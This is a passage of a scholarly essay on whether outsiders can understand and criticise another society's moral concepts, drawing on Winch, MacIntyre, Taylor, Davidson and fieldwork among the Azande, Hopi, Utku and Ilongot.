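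This explains the blown water well, but it doesn't explain as well when the Azande tried to identify a witch. According to Evans-Pritchard, hunters looked for the witch at the height of the season, when exposing him might still bring them game, and thought it useless once the season was over. A man who had recovered from a snakebite did not ask who had caused it. People who mainly wanted to express an attitude could have done so just as well afterwards. Winch could reply that he denied only that the rites were *nothing but* mistaken technique. But if the hunters partly wanted game, then whether exposing a witch brings game is their question too, and a European can answer it without changing the subject.

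### Birth, death and sexual relations

An observer who must extend her idea of what can matter needs somewhere to start. Winch thought that every society must have some conception of birth, death and sexual relations, which he called limiting notions. He took the idea from Giambattista Vico, who observed that all nations, however remote from one another, have some religion, marry with ceremony and bury their dead.

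Winch meant more than the biological facts of birth, mating and death, which humans share with animals. Human beings also have a conception of their lives, and he thought that these notions mark its limits. A man's death is the end of his life, not an event within it like the loss of a leg, and the thought of death may make him ask what his life as a whole amounts to. His birth places him among particular relatives before he has chosen anything. Winch thought that being a man or a woman affects the whole of a person's life in a way that being a carpenter need not. Customs vary enormously, but every society has to give a central place to these matters, so an observer can begin by asking how the people she is studying understand them.

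Lukes calls these closing remarks "rather dark". They do help explain how a visitor could come to understand "chaste", since she too comes from a family and knows what sexual jealousy is. They also help with the Azande, for whom nearly every death called for vengeance. But a visitor can know that a concept has to do with death without knowing which deaths it covers. And some concepts are not obviously connected with any of the three. When Kisanga held up a split bowl as proof that his neighbours envied him, for example, he was thinking about his work and his reputation.

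### MacIntyre's replies

The first part of Winch's essay deals with Evans-Pritchard, and the second tries to refute MacIntyre's criticisms of Evans-Pritchard and of Winch himself. In 1962 MacIntyre had written that the explanation of why a society takes certain standards to be rational begins with the fact that they are rational. Winch answered that the standards of different societies do not always coincide.

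MacIntyre argues that an observer has to decide whether good reasons led someone to a belief before she knows what sort of explanation to look for, and that she has to decide this by standards she accepts herself. If a Zande says that termites brought down the granary, she can explain his belief by saying that termites did it and he saw the holes. But if he says that his neighbour's envy brought it down at that moment, an observer who does not believe in witchcraft must look elsewhere for an explanation, perhaps to old quarrels or to the ready excuses for an oracle's failures.

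A false belief may still be reasonable. A man who relies on an oracle that everyone around him trusts, and who tests each answer twice, does not seem foolish. Evans-Pritchard said that one could call Azande beliefs mystical, but could not call the way the Azande used them illogical or even uncritical. MacIntyre could accept this, because in *Rationality and the Explanation of Action* (1971) he took the charge of irrationality to concern how people come to hold a belief and how they treat objections to it. On this view, the observer has to assess the Azande's procedures, as the Azande themselves did when they ranked one oracle above another.

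MacIntyre also objected that Winch treated the standards of a practice as if they had no history. People revise their standards, sometimes because they find the old ones unsatisfactory. The Azande have since changed theirs. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that *benge* has disappeared, and that people who still speak of it with sorrow now use the *dabaya*, a neighbouring people's oracle. The operator cuts a chicken's throat, and the verdict depends on where the bird dies and how the carcass lies. An observer who had learnt in 1928 what settled an accusation would be wrong today. This supports MacIntyre's claim that standards change, but Markó does not suggest that the Azande gave up *benge* because they found it unreliable.

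MacIntyre's best-known example of confused insiders is in *After Virtue* (1981). Captain Cook's sailors were surprised to find that Polynesians who seemed relaxed about sex strictly forbade men and women to eat together. When the sailors asked why, the islanders told them that it was taboo, but asking what "taboo" meant taught them little more. The word cannot simply have meant "forbidden", since the islanders offered it as the reason for the prohibition. MacIntyre concluded that they no longer understood the word, because the rules had outlasted the system of beliefs that once made sense of them. He was struck by how easily King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819.

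MacIntyre then imagined Polynesian philosophers analysing the word "taboo". One says that it names a special property which ordinary observation cannot detect. Another, like Hare, says that it expresses a prescription for everyone. Both would overlook the history that explains why people still use the word. MacIntyre suspected that modern Europeans use "wrong" and "ought" in much the same way.

The evidence from Cook's voyage is too weak for the use MacIntyre made of it. The sailors knew little of the language, and people can grasp the point of a concept without being able to state it. When Evans-Pritchard asked how witchcraft killed, young Azande told him to ask an older man or a witch-doctor. The older men and witch-doctors knew no more, yet all of them knew what to do about a witch. The events of 1819 are better evidence that the taboos had lost their authority, though the king's cousin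 died fighting for the old order.

If MacIntyre was right about Hawaii, the islanders could still tell taboo acts from permitted ones, and the distinction still moved them, but they could not have explained why it mattered. An outsider who pieced together the older beliefs might have explained it better than any of them. So a visitor who cannot discover the point of a local concept may not have looked hard enough, or the concept may no longer have a point.

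### A second first language

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre asked much more of the outsider than he had before. Someone who learns a foreign language by matching its phrases to phrases in her own will miss whatever has no match, and may never notice. He thought she should learn it as a "second first language", as a child does, by living among its speakers and talking with them. Only then can she tell which parts she cannot translate.

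MacIntyre's example is a city in Ireland that had two names around 1700. Irish speakers called it Doire Columcille, after the oak grove of St Columba, while English-speaking Protestants called it Londonderry, after the London merchants who had established a settlement there. Each name implied a view about whose city it was. Williams's outsider could avoid the pupils' slang by using the building's ordinary name, but neither community in MacIntyre's example had a neutral name for the city. A person who knew both languages well could explain what each name implied and would understand why neither translated the other.

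MacIntyre wanted people who could think in two traditions because they could criticise either one. He thought that a tradition of enquiry sometimes meets problems it cannot solve by its own standards. A rival tradition may be able to solve them and explain why the first could not. Only someone who has learnt to think in both can discover this, and she may find that her own tradition is the one that cannot solve its problems.

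It is less clear that an adult can learn a second first language and remain an outsider, since children pick up loyalties and fears along with their words. Evans-Pritchard's own experience suggests that an adult's dissent can survive, with some effort. He kept a supply of *benge* for his household and neighbours, ran his affairs by its verdicts, and found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew. He also admitted that he used to react to misfortune as if witchcraft had caused it, and often had to check himself. But he still argued against such explanations. When a boy blamed witchcraft for a festering cut on his toe, Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and had knocked his foot on a stump. The boy replied that he had been looking out for stumps, and that most cuts heal.

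### Taylor's language of contrast

Charles Taylor thought that an account of another society need not be in either its language or ours. In a passage that Rothfork quotes in his teaching notes, Taylor proposes "a language of perspicuous contrast", which could describe both ways of life as alternative possibilities in relation to concerns that all human beings have.

Modern Europeans usually distinguish between finding out how the world works, in order to control it, and coming to terms with their place in it. Taylor suggested that people who practise magic may not separate the two. A European who asks which of these an Azande rite is for will see either a failed technique or an expression of feeling. Taylor's suggestion would fit the hunters, who apparently hoped that exposing a witch would bring back the game and end the ill will. If Taylor is right, the European also learns something about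 himself, since he may never have noticed that he separates the two.

The contrast leaves room for criticism, unlike a description that keeps to terms the Azande would accept. Gracia Calandín stresses that Taylor thought people could move between incommensurable languages and still judge one superior to another. Taylor believed the success of modern technology is hard for anyone to ignore, whatever their other aims. But people who have gained technological control may have lost something by separating it from the search for a place in the world.

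A language of contrast will not do everything the local concept does. A visitor to the village might explain that its people connect sexual restraint with the honour of brothers, while her own people connect it, if at all, with sincerity. That could be a good account of why chastity matters there, but to judge a new case, like that of the hidden letters, she would still have to think as the villagers do.

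### Whether understanding brings criticism with it

Many people who have mastered a thick concept have never questioned it, so the ability to criticise it cannot be a condition of mastery. But an outsider may need to understand a concept before she can criticise it well, and how much she must understand depends on what she is criticising. To tell the wood-carver that he suspects the wrong neighbour, she must be able to follow an accusation as the Azande do. To say that there are no witches, she hardly needs to know more than that witches are supposed to do harm by mystical means. To say that chastity is bad for daughters, a newcomer to the village would need to know far more, because the criticism depends on what the villagers ask of daughters and what the daughters get in return.

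In *Wittgensteinian Fideism*, the philosopher Kai Nielsen attacks the view that only someone with a participant's understanding can criticise a way of life, and only from within and one part at a time. Winch's remarks about the Azande can easily sound like an endorsement of that view. But H. O. Mounce, in a critique that shares the title of Winch's paper, *Understanding a Primitive Society*, notes that Winch himself called some magical practices irrational. Winch's main advice was to find out what people are doing before judging whether they do it well, and by 1988 MacIntyre would have agreed.

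They also agreed that this kind of understanding may change the observer, although Winch expected a change in her idea of what can matter and MacIntyre expected a change in her beliefs. Winch thought that Europeans failed to see the point of other people's lives partly because so much of their own lives had become pointless. Taylor's 1980s essay *Understanding and ethnocentricity* gives a reason to expect such a change. People use theories about human life to define themselves as well as to describe others, so an observer who revises her theory to make room for the Azande may come to see her own life differently. She can do this without adopting their values. For example, a European might come to think that he deals badly with envy and still not want to use the poison oracle.

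The Azande were under more pressure to change than their observers were. The colonial government refused to recognise witchcraft as a cause of death and dismissed the oracles as superstition. Evans-Pritchard considered African belief in witchcraft intellectually coherent, and he thought it useless to argue against it so long as people had to act on it every day. He expected the belief to weaken only when the institutions around it decayed. It had already weakened among children who grew up at mission stations and never went back to their parents' way of life.

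## The anthropologist who thinks a morality largely false

Evans-Pritchard thought that every Zande accusation of witchcraft was false, yet he claimed to understand what the accusers meant. Anthropologists who have lived among a people and learned what they praise and condemn sometimes say the same about that people's morality, that they understand it and think most of it is mistaken. The anthropologist Monica Heintz asks whether ethnographers can preserve the dignity of other cultures in their writing when they may personally disapprove of those cultures' values. Some philosophers see a worse difficulty, because they hold that nobody can understand a morality without believing it is largely true. If they are right, an anthropologist who says "I understand how these people think about right and wrong, and they are mostly mistaken" is being incoherent.

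These philosophers rely on an argument by the American philosopher Donald Davidson about what it takes to interpret anyone. Davidson himself applied it to values in essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

### Interpreting from scratch

Davidson imagined an interpreter who begins with no dictionary and no idea of what the people around her think. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the circle she faces: she can't tell what a speaker's sentence means without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what it means. Davidson has her hold belief steady while she studies meaning, by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about the surroundings they share. If he accepts a certain sentence when it rains nearby and rejects it when the rain stops, she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. She has further evidence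 if he is less confident of it when he can hardly see outside and more confident when he hears a patter on the roof.

Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and Davidson thought that an interpreter has no other way to begin. Charity makes widespread error hard to find. Suppose the anthropologist has translated a word as "goat", and then hears that these goats have feathers, lay eggs and roost in the rafters. It is far more likely that the word means "hen" than that the people believe this about goats, since hens are what prompt them to use it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *conceptual schemes* explains that Davidson thought the causes of a belief help to determine what it is about.

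According to the lecture notes *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, an interpreter who can find no translation that makes the speakers largely right will come to doubt that they are speaking a language at all. She should not doubt it too soon, as Darwin did when he took the speech of the people he met in Patagonia for a series of grunts. In the 1880s the missionary Thomas Bridges found that their language had a complex structure and a vocabulary nobody had suspected. Davidson took this story from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, who added that many people found few words for moral ideas in such languages and assumed that the speakers had no such ideas.

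An observer has to work out people's beliefs together with their wants, as well as with the meanings of their words. In one of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to see into the next valley. He can climb an easy mountain that may or may not have the view, or a harder one that certainly has it. For him, the best outcome is getting the view from the easy mountain, and the worst is climbing it and finding no view. Suppose he values the hard climb exactly halfway between the two. If he chooses it, he must think the easy mountain offers no better than an even chance of a view. But if he would hate to miss the view, he might place the hard climb nine-tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best, and would then choose it even if he gave the easy mountain an 80 per cent chance. An onlooker who sees only which path he takes cannot work out what he believes until she has some idea of what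 he wants.

So the interpreter must also make assumptions about what people value. Davidson said that she must match their values to her own, but only enough of them "to give point to our differences".

### The argument against the anthropologist

Applied to morality, the argument runs as follows.

1. An interpreter can work out what people mean only by assuming that they are mostly right, by her own standards, about what they are discussing.
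2. If her translation makes them mostly wrong about a subject, she loses her evidence that they are discussing that subject.
3. This is as true of moral words as of words for weather and animals.
4. So if her translation makes a people's moral judgments mostly wrong, she has no reason to think that they are moral judgments.
5. So nobody could recognise a wholly alien morality as a morality.

David Cooper, who had earlier defended the logic of the Azande, gave an argument of this kind in *Moral Relativism* (1978). He held that we can identify other people's beliefs as moral ones only if those beliefs agree very largely with our own. Two societies may therefore disagree about many moral matters, but only against a background of agreement.

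Susan Hurley reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Reasons* (1989). She thought the general concept of what one ought to do depends on more specific reasons, such as justice and kindness. On this view, if a people recognised none of the specific reasons we do, we could not identify anything as their opinion about what they ought to do. Samuel Scheffler, reviewing her book, observed that people who doubt the objectivity of ethics have always appealed to cultural diversity, which modern travel and communications have made impossible to overlook. If Hurley is right, this diversity cannot go as deep as those doubters suppose.

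Davidson himself was more guarded in places. He wrote that if some speakers' use of words like "good" or "brave" deviates wildly from ours, "it is open to us" to decide that they mean something else by them, but not that we must. He thought that a shared background gives people a common standard by which one can be right and another wrong, but he denied that values are true because people share them. *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* argues that even this case for objectivity does not amount to genuine moral realism.

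### Being wrong about a whole subject

The second step is too strong. Charity applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, and people can be right about most things while always being wrong about one subject. If Evans-Pritchard was right, the Azande were always wrong about witchcraft, but he could still work out what an accusation meant because he agreed with them about so much else.

Hurley could reply that an interpreter cannot separate morality from the rest of what people think and do, as she can with witchcraft. To understand any action, she has to see what the agent found worth doing in it, so she makes assumptions about value from the start. This is a good reply, but the things people find worth doing include eating and keeping warm. An interpreter could agree that these are worthwhile and still reject nearly everything the same people say about duty and shame.

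She might also identify moral words by what people do with them. In 1952 Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who use a certain word to commend people, as the missionary uses "good". The missionary commends the meek and gentle, while the cannibals commend bold people who collect more scalps than average. Hare thought they would understand each other and disagree about whom to admire. They could not disagree in this way if people had to apply a word to the same things to mean the same by it.

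The example works partly because the missionary can imagine admiring boldness. If the islanders seemed to commend people for owning an odd number of pebbles, and couldn't explain why, he would have reason to doubt his translation. So people's use of a word to praise and blame can show that it is evaluative even when they apply it to surprising things, but an interpreter will also expect some intelligible connection between what they praise and what they care about.

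### Sreenivasan's alien thick words

Gopal Sreenivasan used thick concepts to defend the anthropologist in *Understanding Alien Morals* (2001). His sample language contains a significant number of alien thick terms, which belong to somebody else's outlook. He argued that these terms would prevent an interpreter who kept strictly to Davidson's rules from interpreting the language, but that Davidson's own account gives his followers no grounds for concluding that the language is meaningless. An interpreter can correctly state, in her own language, the conditions under which a sentence with an alien thick term would be true, while believing that the sentence is false.

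The headman's word "gopa", for burning one's own grain rather than accepting a rival clan's help, shows how this might work. Suppose an anthropologist decides that "that was gopa" is true if and only if a man refuses help he needs from a rival, though refusing does him real harm, and his refusal is admirable for being such a refusal. She has stated this entirely in English. She must agree with the headman about much, including who offered the grain, who burned it and how hungry the family was. But she sees nothing admirable in such refusals, so she thinks nothing has ever been gopa. She can still explain why the headman applies the word to one man and not to his cousin.

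Her English formula may be too simple. If McDowell was right that no neutral description determines what a thick word applies to, she will sometimes have to ask which refusals the headman's people would admire. She can find that out, as she found out about the grain, without coming to admire those refusals herself.

Williams denied that "that was gopa" implies anything about goodness in general, so on his view the headman speaks truly. The anthropologist's complaint is then that the headman's people would do better not to live by such judgments. This also answers the argument from charity, because she can believe that most of what they say with their thick words is true while rejecting the values behind those words. Sreenivasan's anthropologist and Williams's ethnographer disagree about whether the headman is right, but neither has to adopt his outlook to understand him.

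### Agreeing about facts and wants

Davidson thought that people who had their non-evaluative facts straight and fully understood one another would come to agree on their basic values. If they still differed and nobody could explain why, he took this as a sign of bad interpretation. On this view, agreeing with people about non-moral facts and knowing what they want may not be enough to interpret them well.

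But Davidson counted any difference not due to ignorance or confusion as inexplicable, and differences can have other explanations. The visitor to the village knows that people there mind the hidden letters partly because a girl's lapse shames her brothers. The villagers may have all the facts right. But the visitor grew up where brothers are not responsible for their sisters' conduct, which seems enough to explain why she doesn't mind the letters, so she has no reason to suspect her translation.

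Factual disagreement need not prevent understanding either. Balagangadhara (1988), in *Comparative Anthropology and Moral Domains*, quotes the philosopher Arthur Danto, who thought that the factual beliefs of Eastern civilisations were too alien for Westerners to adopt, and that "in consequence their moral systems are unavailable". That may be true if "unavailable" means that Westerners cannot live by these systems. But a false belief often makes a practice easier to understand. A priest's false belief that the harvest will fail unless he kills a captive explains much of what he does, since he wants his people to eat.

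Knowing what people want helps more, but how much it helps depends on which wants are included. The visitor could not work out what the villagers would say about the letters if she knew only that they wanted food, warmth and safety. She would also need to know that they wanted to keep their brothers from being shamed, and which things shamed a brother. By then she would have learned much of their evaluative outlook in the form of facts about what they want. According to Paul Hurley, in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, Davidson took desires to consist partly of evaluative judgments. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, questions the account of desire that others have used to extend Davidson's argument to norms. But even if wanting something always involves judging it good in some way, the visitor only has to know what the villagers judge good, not share their judgment.

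An interpreter who tries too hard to agree with people may misunderstand them. *A New Approach to Charity*, which is about assessing arguments, discusses the danger of interpreting people from other cultures as claiming just what one would claim oneself. The villagers called a widow unchaste for holding hands with her lodger, though she was being unfaithful to nobody. If the visitor charitably translated "chaste" as "faithful", because she too disapproves of adultery, her translation would make the villagers wrong about the widow, when they were using their own word properly.

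### Whose morality it is

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Moody-Adams examined the anthropological evidence that relativists commonly use and attacked the conceptions of culture behind it. She objected that moralities are rarely unified enough, or separate enough from one another, for anyone to say clearly who is inside and who is outside. Her objection applies to both sides of this dispute, which tend to speak of "their morality" as if it were one thing. Feleppa (2000), in a *Book Review*, reports that Moody-Adams wanted to defend moral objectivity and "a cautious optimism" about what moral philosophy can contribute to everyday moral inquiry.

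The village example supports her view. The villagers argue about a widow who remarried within the year, and at least one woman who grew up there finds the whole sexual morality absurd. A visitor who calls that morality largely false may be agreeing with that woman, and perhaps with some of the daughters. If the visitor learned about chastity mostly from the elders, she may also have mistaken their view for everyone's.

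The terms "insider" and "outsider" are still useful, but someone can share only part of an outlook. The visitor may agree with the mothers that the girl with the letters deceived people who trusted her, but deny that the girl harmed her brothers. The visitor is then an insider to one of the concerns behind "unchaste" and an outsider to another.

Moody-Adams's objection gives the anthropologist reason to expect some common ground, but it rests on what actual societies are like. Davidson thought he could show, before studying any society, that common ground must exist with anyone who can be understood.

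### How much an interpreter has to share

Whether a morality is "largely false" depends partly on which beliefs one counts. The visitor filled her notebook with cases about barns, letters and snowbound couples. She did not write down that the villagers think parents should feed their children, or that nobody should push a neighbour into the river, because she took these beliefs for granted. If she counted all such beliefs, she would probably agree with most of the villagers' morality. When she calls it largely false, she means the parts that struck her as peculiar to them, and Davidson's argument is compatible with her being right about those.

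An anthropologist who also rejected the obvious parts of the morality would have more trouble. *Language and the Objectivity of Value* defends the thesis that all thinking creatures share certain basic values. It is hard to see how anyone could interpret people who were indifferent to pain, hunger and the deaths of their children, because their behaviour would give little indication of what they were trying to do.

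She also has to find some of her own standards of reasoning in what they say. If a speaker accepts a compound sentence when, and only when, he accepts both its parts, she takes the word that joins them to mean "and", and so credits him with a simple piece of logic. Winch wanted observers to look for a people's own standards of rationality, but Davidson thought an interpreter has only her own to begin with. Davidson allowed for mistakes, especially in long sentences or when people are distracted. O'Brien, in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, thinks Davidson still required too much logic. O'Brien argues that we could understand an imaginary community called Gullible that Davidson's approach seems to rule out, and that empathy also limits whom we can understand.

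If people were too unlike us for even this much agreement, an anthropologist might have to describe them in other terms. *Thick description, fat syntax, and alternative conceptual systems* (1997) suggests that she could describe their mental states well in the style of some cognitive psychology, without the usual talk of beliefs and desires. Such a description might predict what they would say next, but it is unclear whether it would let her argue with them about a hard case, as the visitor can argue about the letters.

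Davidson held that the more basic a norm is to making sense of someone, the less sense it makes to say we disagree with him about it. The villagers' norms of chastity are not basic in this way. The visitor could follow what people said about rain, goats and the price of milk long before she understood why anyone minded a shut door. She came to understand this by relying on things she already knew about, such as shame and broken trust, and she did not have to agree that the girl in the barn had done anything wrong.

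## Fieldworkers learning moral vocabularies among the Hopi, the Utku and the Ilongot

Davidson's interpreter, Williams's ethnographer and the visitor to the village are imaginary, but real fieldworkers have lived among strangers and learned the words they use to praise and blame. A few have written candidly about what they got wrong. Fieldworkers' accounts are some of the best evidence about outsiders, though fieldworkers seldom set out to test their own grasp of a word.

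### Emic and etic

Anthropologists call an account emic if it uses insiders' distinctions, and etic if it uses the observer's own categories. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetic description classifies speech sounds the same way for every language, while a phonemic one deals with a single language and keeps only the differences its speakers use to tell words apart. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the *r* in "great" differently (Mostowlansky and Rota 2020, *Emic and etic*), but English speakers hear the same word. They hear a different word if the *r* in "rip" is changed to an *l*.

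Pike thought one could describe all behaviour in these two ways. Two members of a parliament may make identical statements, one to help pass a bill and the other to delay it. Pike expected an observer to begin with etic categories, because she has no others yet, and gradually replace them with the insiders' own. The rules about touching and seclusion that McDowell's observer drew from his notebook were etic. When the visitor to the village worked out that people there mind those who go looking for an opportunity, she was attempting an emic account.

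The comparison with sounds explains how insiders can follow a distinction they cannot state. English speakers pronounce the two *p*'s in "paper" differently, but few could say whether their language treats them as one sound or two. Similarly, villagers may be unable to say what unchaste acts have in common. But a linguist can discover that *p* and *b* contrast without asking why anybody cares about the difference, since a single sound means nothing by itself. The visitor could not learn much about "chaste" without asking why the villagers care about the distinction.

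The anthropologist Marvin Harris took up Pike's terms in the 1960s for another purpose. He wanted a science of culture that would explain people's behaviour by their economic and ecological circumstances, so he valued etic accounts for their own sake. In southern India, farmers told him that they fed male and female calves alike and that the males died more often because they were weaker. The farmers had no use for male draught animals, and their religion forbade them to slaughter cattle. Harris concluded that they were culling the male calves by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. He could not have learned this only by listening to the farmers, but counting dead calves alone would not have shown him that they thought slaughter wrong.

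### What tests an emic account

Pike held that two things differ emically only when they draw different responses from people acting within the system. Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, objected that this might mean an observer need only watch how people react. He thought watching yields only etic distinctions, and that strangers who guess at other people's thoughts will project their own. In a small Brazilian town, he had noticed children going to school in one shoe. When he asked why, the children and their parents told him that two shoes were better, but that siblings were sharing a pair to save money. Before he asked, it had seemed reasonable to infer that the children preferred to go barefoot and thought one shoe better than two.

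Harris wanted the observer to ask questions. If she thinks she has found a rule that people follow, she should use it to predict what they will call appropriate, and a wrong prediction counts against the rule. If two rules predict equally well, she has no reason to think that only one of them is in people's heads. In *Critique of Phenomenology and Castaneda's 'anthropology'*, Harris described emic research as making the native informant the "ultimate judge" of whether the observer's account is adequate.

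Asking an informant would have spared McDowell's observer much of the trouble over the snowbound couples. But informants cannot have the final say on who is chaste, since the whole village may believe a false rumour. They are better judges of what would make someone unchaste, though even there they may disagree or tell a guest what she seems to want to hear. Harris himself complained elsewhere that ethnographers teach their informants how to teach them. Pike's test is useful because people also respond when nobody is questioning them. If the villagers said that chastity matters as much in men as in women but only ever shamed the women, the visitor would have to both listen and watch to notice the discrepancy.

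Pike and Harris debated the terms "emic" and "etic" in 1988. According to Mostowlansky and Rota, Pike argued that a scientist's etic categories are only the emic categories of another community, the scientific one. Harris replied that if this were so, there could be no science of social life. Pike's point also applies to fieldworkers, who learned in their own community to record who was married to whom and who touched whom. But these categories need not be evaluative, since anyone can see whether two people touched, whatever a community's reasons for recording it.

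### Geertz on doing without special empathy

Clifford Geertz thought that debates of this kind had made understanding seem more mysterious than it is. *From the Native's Point of View* (Geertz, 1974) begins with the private diary of Bronislaw Malinowski, who had done more than anyone to create the image of the fieldworker as exceptionally tactful and sympathetic. The diary, which Malinowski's widow published, showed that he was often rude about the people he lived with and spent much of his time wishing he were somewhere else. Geertz asked how Malinowski had come to know how these people thought and felt if he had no special gift for feeling as they did.

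Geertz borrowed the distinction between experience-near and experience-distant concepts from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. People use experience-near concepts effortlessly to describe what they and their neighbours feel and do, often without noticing that they are using concepts. Specialists use experience-distant concepts for their own purposes. "Love" is experience-near and the psychoanalyst's "object cathexis" is experience-distant, though the difference is one of degree. An ethnographer needs both kinds, because a witch's ethnography of witchcraft would be limited to what witches can see, while a geometer's would leave out what it is like to live with witchcraft.

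Geertz examined the words, titles and ceremonies in which people presented themselves to one another, rather than trying to imagine being one of them, as Williams's ethnographer does. In Java, people judged each other as *alus*, meaning refined, smooth or polished, or *kasar*, meaning coarse or rude. Both seem to be thick concepts. A Javanese man aimed to make his feelings *alus* through religious discipline and his behaviour *alus* through an elaborate etiquette. Geertz met a young man whose wife had suddenly died, and who greeted everyone with a set smile and formal apologies for her absence. The man told him that one has to be "smooth inside and out". The Javanese regarded feeling and behaviour as two separate things to put in order, so his smile did not misrepresent his feelings, though an American might have thought him cold or insincere.

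Geertz disagreed with translators who had rendered the Balinese word *lek* as "shame". He thought it was closer to stage fright, the fear of bungling a public role and letting the person behind it show. He argued that nobody could understand *lek* without understanding how far the Balinese treat social life as theatre, just as nobody could understand a catcher's mitt without knowing about baseball.

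Geertz probably disagrees with Williams less than it appears. He said that an ethnographer needs normal powers of sympathy, and he compared understanding other people's inner lives to catching an allusion or seeing a joke. A person can see a joke without laughing, but can hardly see it without some idea of why others laugh. A more serious difficulty is that Geertz did not describe how he checked his interpretation of *lek*. "Stage fright" and "shame" should not fit every case equally well. If a man performed his part in a ceremony flawlessly but had secretly cheated his brother, he would have more reason for shame than for stage fright. Geertz did not report asking anyone in Bali about such a case.

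### Brandt's questions to the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt interviewed Hopi informants in Arizona for his book *Hopi Ethics* (1954), asking what they thought of particular kinds of conduct and why. He wanted to find out whether moral disagreements remain when people agree about the facts.

Brandt's best-known example concerns Hopi children, who sometimes caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt, who did object, looked for a belief about birds that would explain the difference. He did not find that the Hopi thought birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death. He cautiously concluded that he and his informants disagreed about values.

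Interviews suit this kind of question because the interviewer can change one fact at a time instead of waiting for cases to arise. But failing to find a relevant belief is weak evidence that there is none, especially when informants have never needed to discuss the subject. Moody-Adams doubted that Brandt had ruled out every relevant difference in belief.

His best-known result is also better evidence of what the Hopi permitted than of their thick concepts. The question of whether it is wrong to treat birds roughly uses a thin concept, "wrong". The Hopi have richer words, including *qahopi*, literally "not Hopi", which they use of people who behave badly. A visitor could collect many verdicts of "wrong" and "not wrong" without learning which wrongs are *qahopi*, or what a grandmother is telling a child when she uses the word. To learn that, the visitor would have to hear the word in use,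 and it would help to be there when someone misused it.

### Briggs and the Utku

In August 1963 Jean Briggs arrived in the Canadian Arctic to live with the Utku, an Inuit group of between twenty and thirty-five people who were the only inhabitants of a vast area of tundra. She intended to study shamans, but found that the Utku were devout Anglicans, long since converted by missionaries. A family adopted her as a daughter. Her book *Never in Anger* (1970) describes how the Utku managed their emotions and how badly she managed her own.

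The Utku expected everyone over about six to have *ihuma*, which Briggs translated as mind, reason or will. Dixon writes in *What is anger?* that people with *ihuma* kept calm and met accidents with laughter or a shrug. When a fourteen-year-old boy shed a tear as his father was about to leave for hospital, perhaps for good, his sister and others laughed at him for being childish. Briggs never saw her adoptive father, Inuttiaq, lose his temper. Yet some Utku were uneasy about him, because they thought that a man who never got angry might kill if he ever did. An outsider who assumed that the Utku always thought calmer was better would not have expected this unease.

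Briggs sulked, snapped at people and said no when she should have said yes. After about a year, some visiting American fishermen who had already broken one of the camp's two canoes asked to borrow the other. Inuttiaq had told her in private to say that he did not want to lend it, so she told them that. She called this her worst sin in *Emotions Have Many Faces* (Briggs 2000). Inuttiaq had been expressing a wish, and he would never have refused white men to their faces. When the Americans left the next day because they were afraid of the ice, the camp assumed that they were angry and feared reprisals. The whole camp then ostracised her.

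Briggs did not notice, because the Utku were so subtle about it that she put her low spirits down to tiredness and homesickness. She found out when she read letters to the missionaries that two of the Utku had given her to keep for the next plane. The letters described her as unhappy, easily angered and unable to learn how to behave. She was not sure whether the writers had meant her to read them.

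She learned very little from the ostracism itself, since she did not know it was happening. She learned more from the letters, which gave her the hosts' own description of what was wrong, and she began to look for the small signals she had been missing. At first she thought her temper mattered so much only because the Utku had stricter rules than she did about showing feelings. Later she realised that they valued the feelings themselves differently. They thought of a happy person as safe and an angry person as someone who might kill.

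Three years after that first stay ended, she went back to the same family and wrote down every emotion word she heard and how people used it. She also asked for definitions. When she asked Inuttiaq what *katsungngaittuq* meant, he reminded her of a time four years earlier when his father-in-law had not wanted to take her fishing. She had asked directly whether she could go, which forced the old man to refuse her directly. Later, when Inuttiaq's two-year-old daughter whined for oats in her tea, he pointed out that the girl was being *katsungngaittuq*.

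This is a good example of how hosts can teach a thick concept. An English speaker would not naturally group a polite request to go fishing with a toddler's whining, but both seem to belong together because they put pressure on someone else. Pressure is worse where people find it painful to refuse, as the canoe affair had shown. Briggs might have guessed from this that a hint would be acceptable, because an old man could ignore it.

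Briggs found other Utku words that cut across English ones. The Utku distinguished *naklik-*, a protective love mixed with pity, from *unga-*, the needy attachment of a small child, but combined fear, respect and shame in *ilira-*, which a person feels towards someone who might scold or refuse them. They had no single word for anger. Dixon counts five terms for the aggressive side of what Briggs grouped as ill temper, including one for scolding and another for physical attack. So "anger", in the title of her book, is an outsider's (etic) category. Inuttiaq used the word for scolding when he told her how Jesus drove the money changers from the temple. The story embarrassed him, and he explained that Jesus had done it only once and that the money changers had been very bad. A listener who knew only that the Utku disapproved of anger could have predicted his embarrassment, but might not have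 predicted that he would excuse Jesus in this way.

Briggs does not list cases that she judged for herself before asking her hosts, so it is hard to say how well she could apply these words to new cases. She also admitted that she wanted to find deep differences between people of different cultures, and she was delighted when she did. But she had not wanted to find that she was a bad daughter, which makes that part of her evidence more convincing.

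Briggs's trouble with the Utku also shows that insiders can correct an outsider's conduct as well as her use of words. They ostracised her for how she behaved, not for misusing a word. She could have understood *ihuma* perfectly and still shown too little of it, just as a bad-tempered Englishman may know exactly what patience is. A placid visitor could also have pleased everyone without understanding *ihuma* at all.

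### The Rosaldos and the Ilongot

Between 1967 and 1974, Renato and Michelle Rosaldo spent thirty months living with the Ilongot, about 3,500 people in the hills of northern Luzon in the Philippines. Ilongot men used to cut off human heads and throw them away rather than keep them as trophies. The word the Rosaldos found hardest was *liget*. According to NPR's *Invisibilia* (2017), Renato first took it to mean something like "energetic" or "productive". Then some Ilongot friends heard a recording of a man who had since died. They told Renato that it made their hearts feel *liget* and made them want to take a head.

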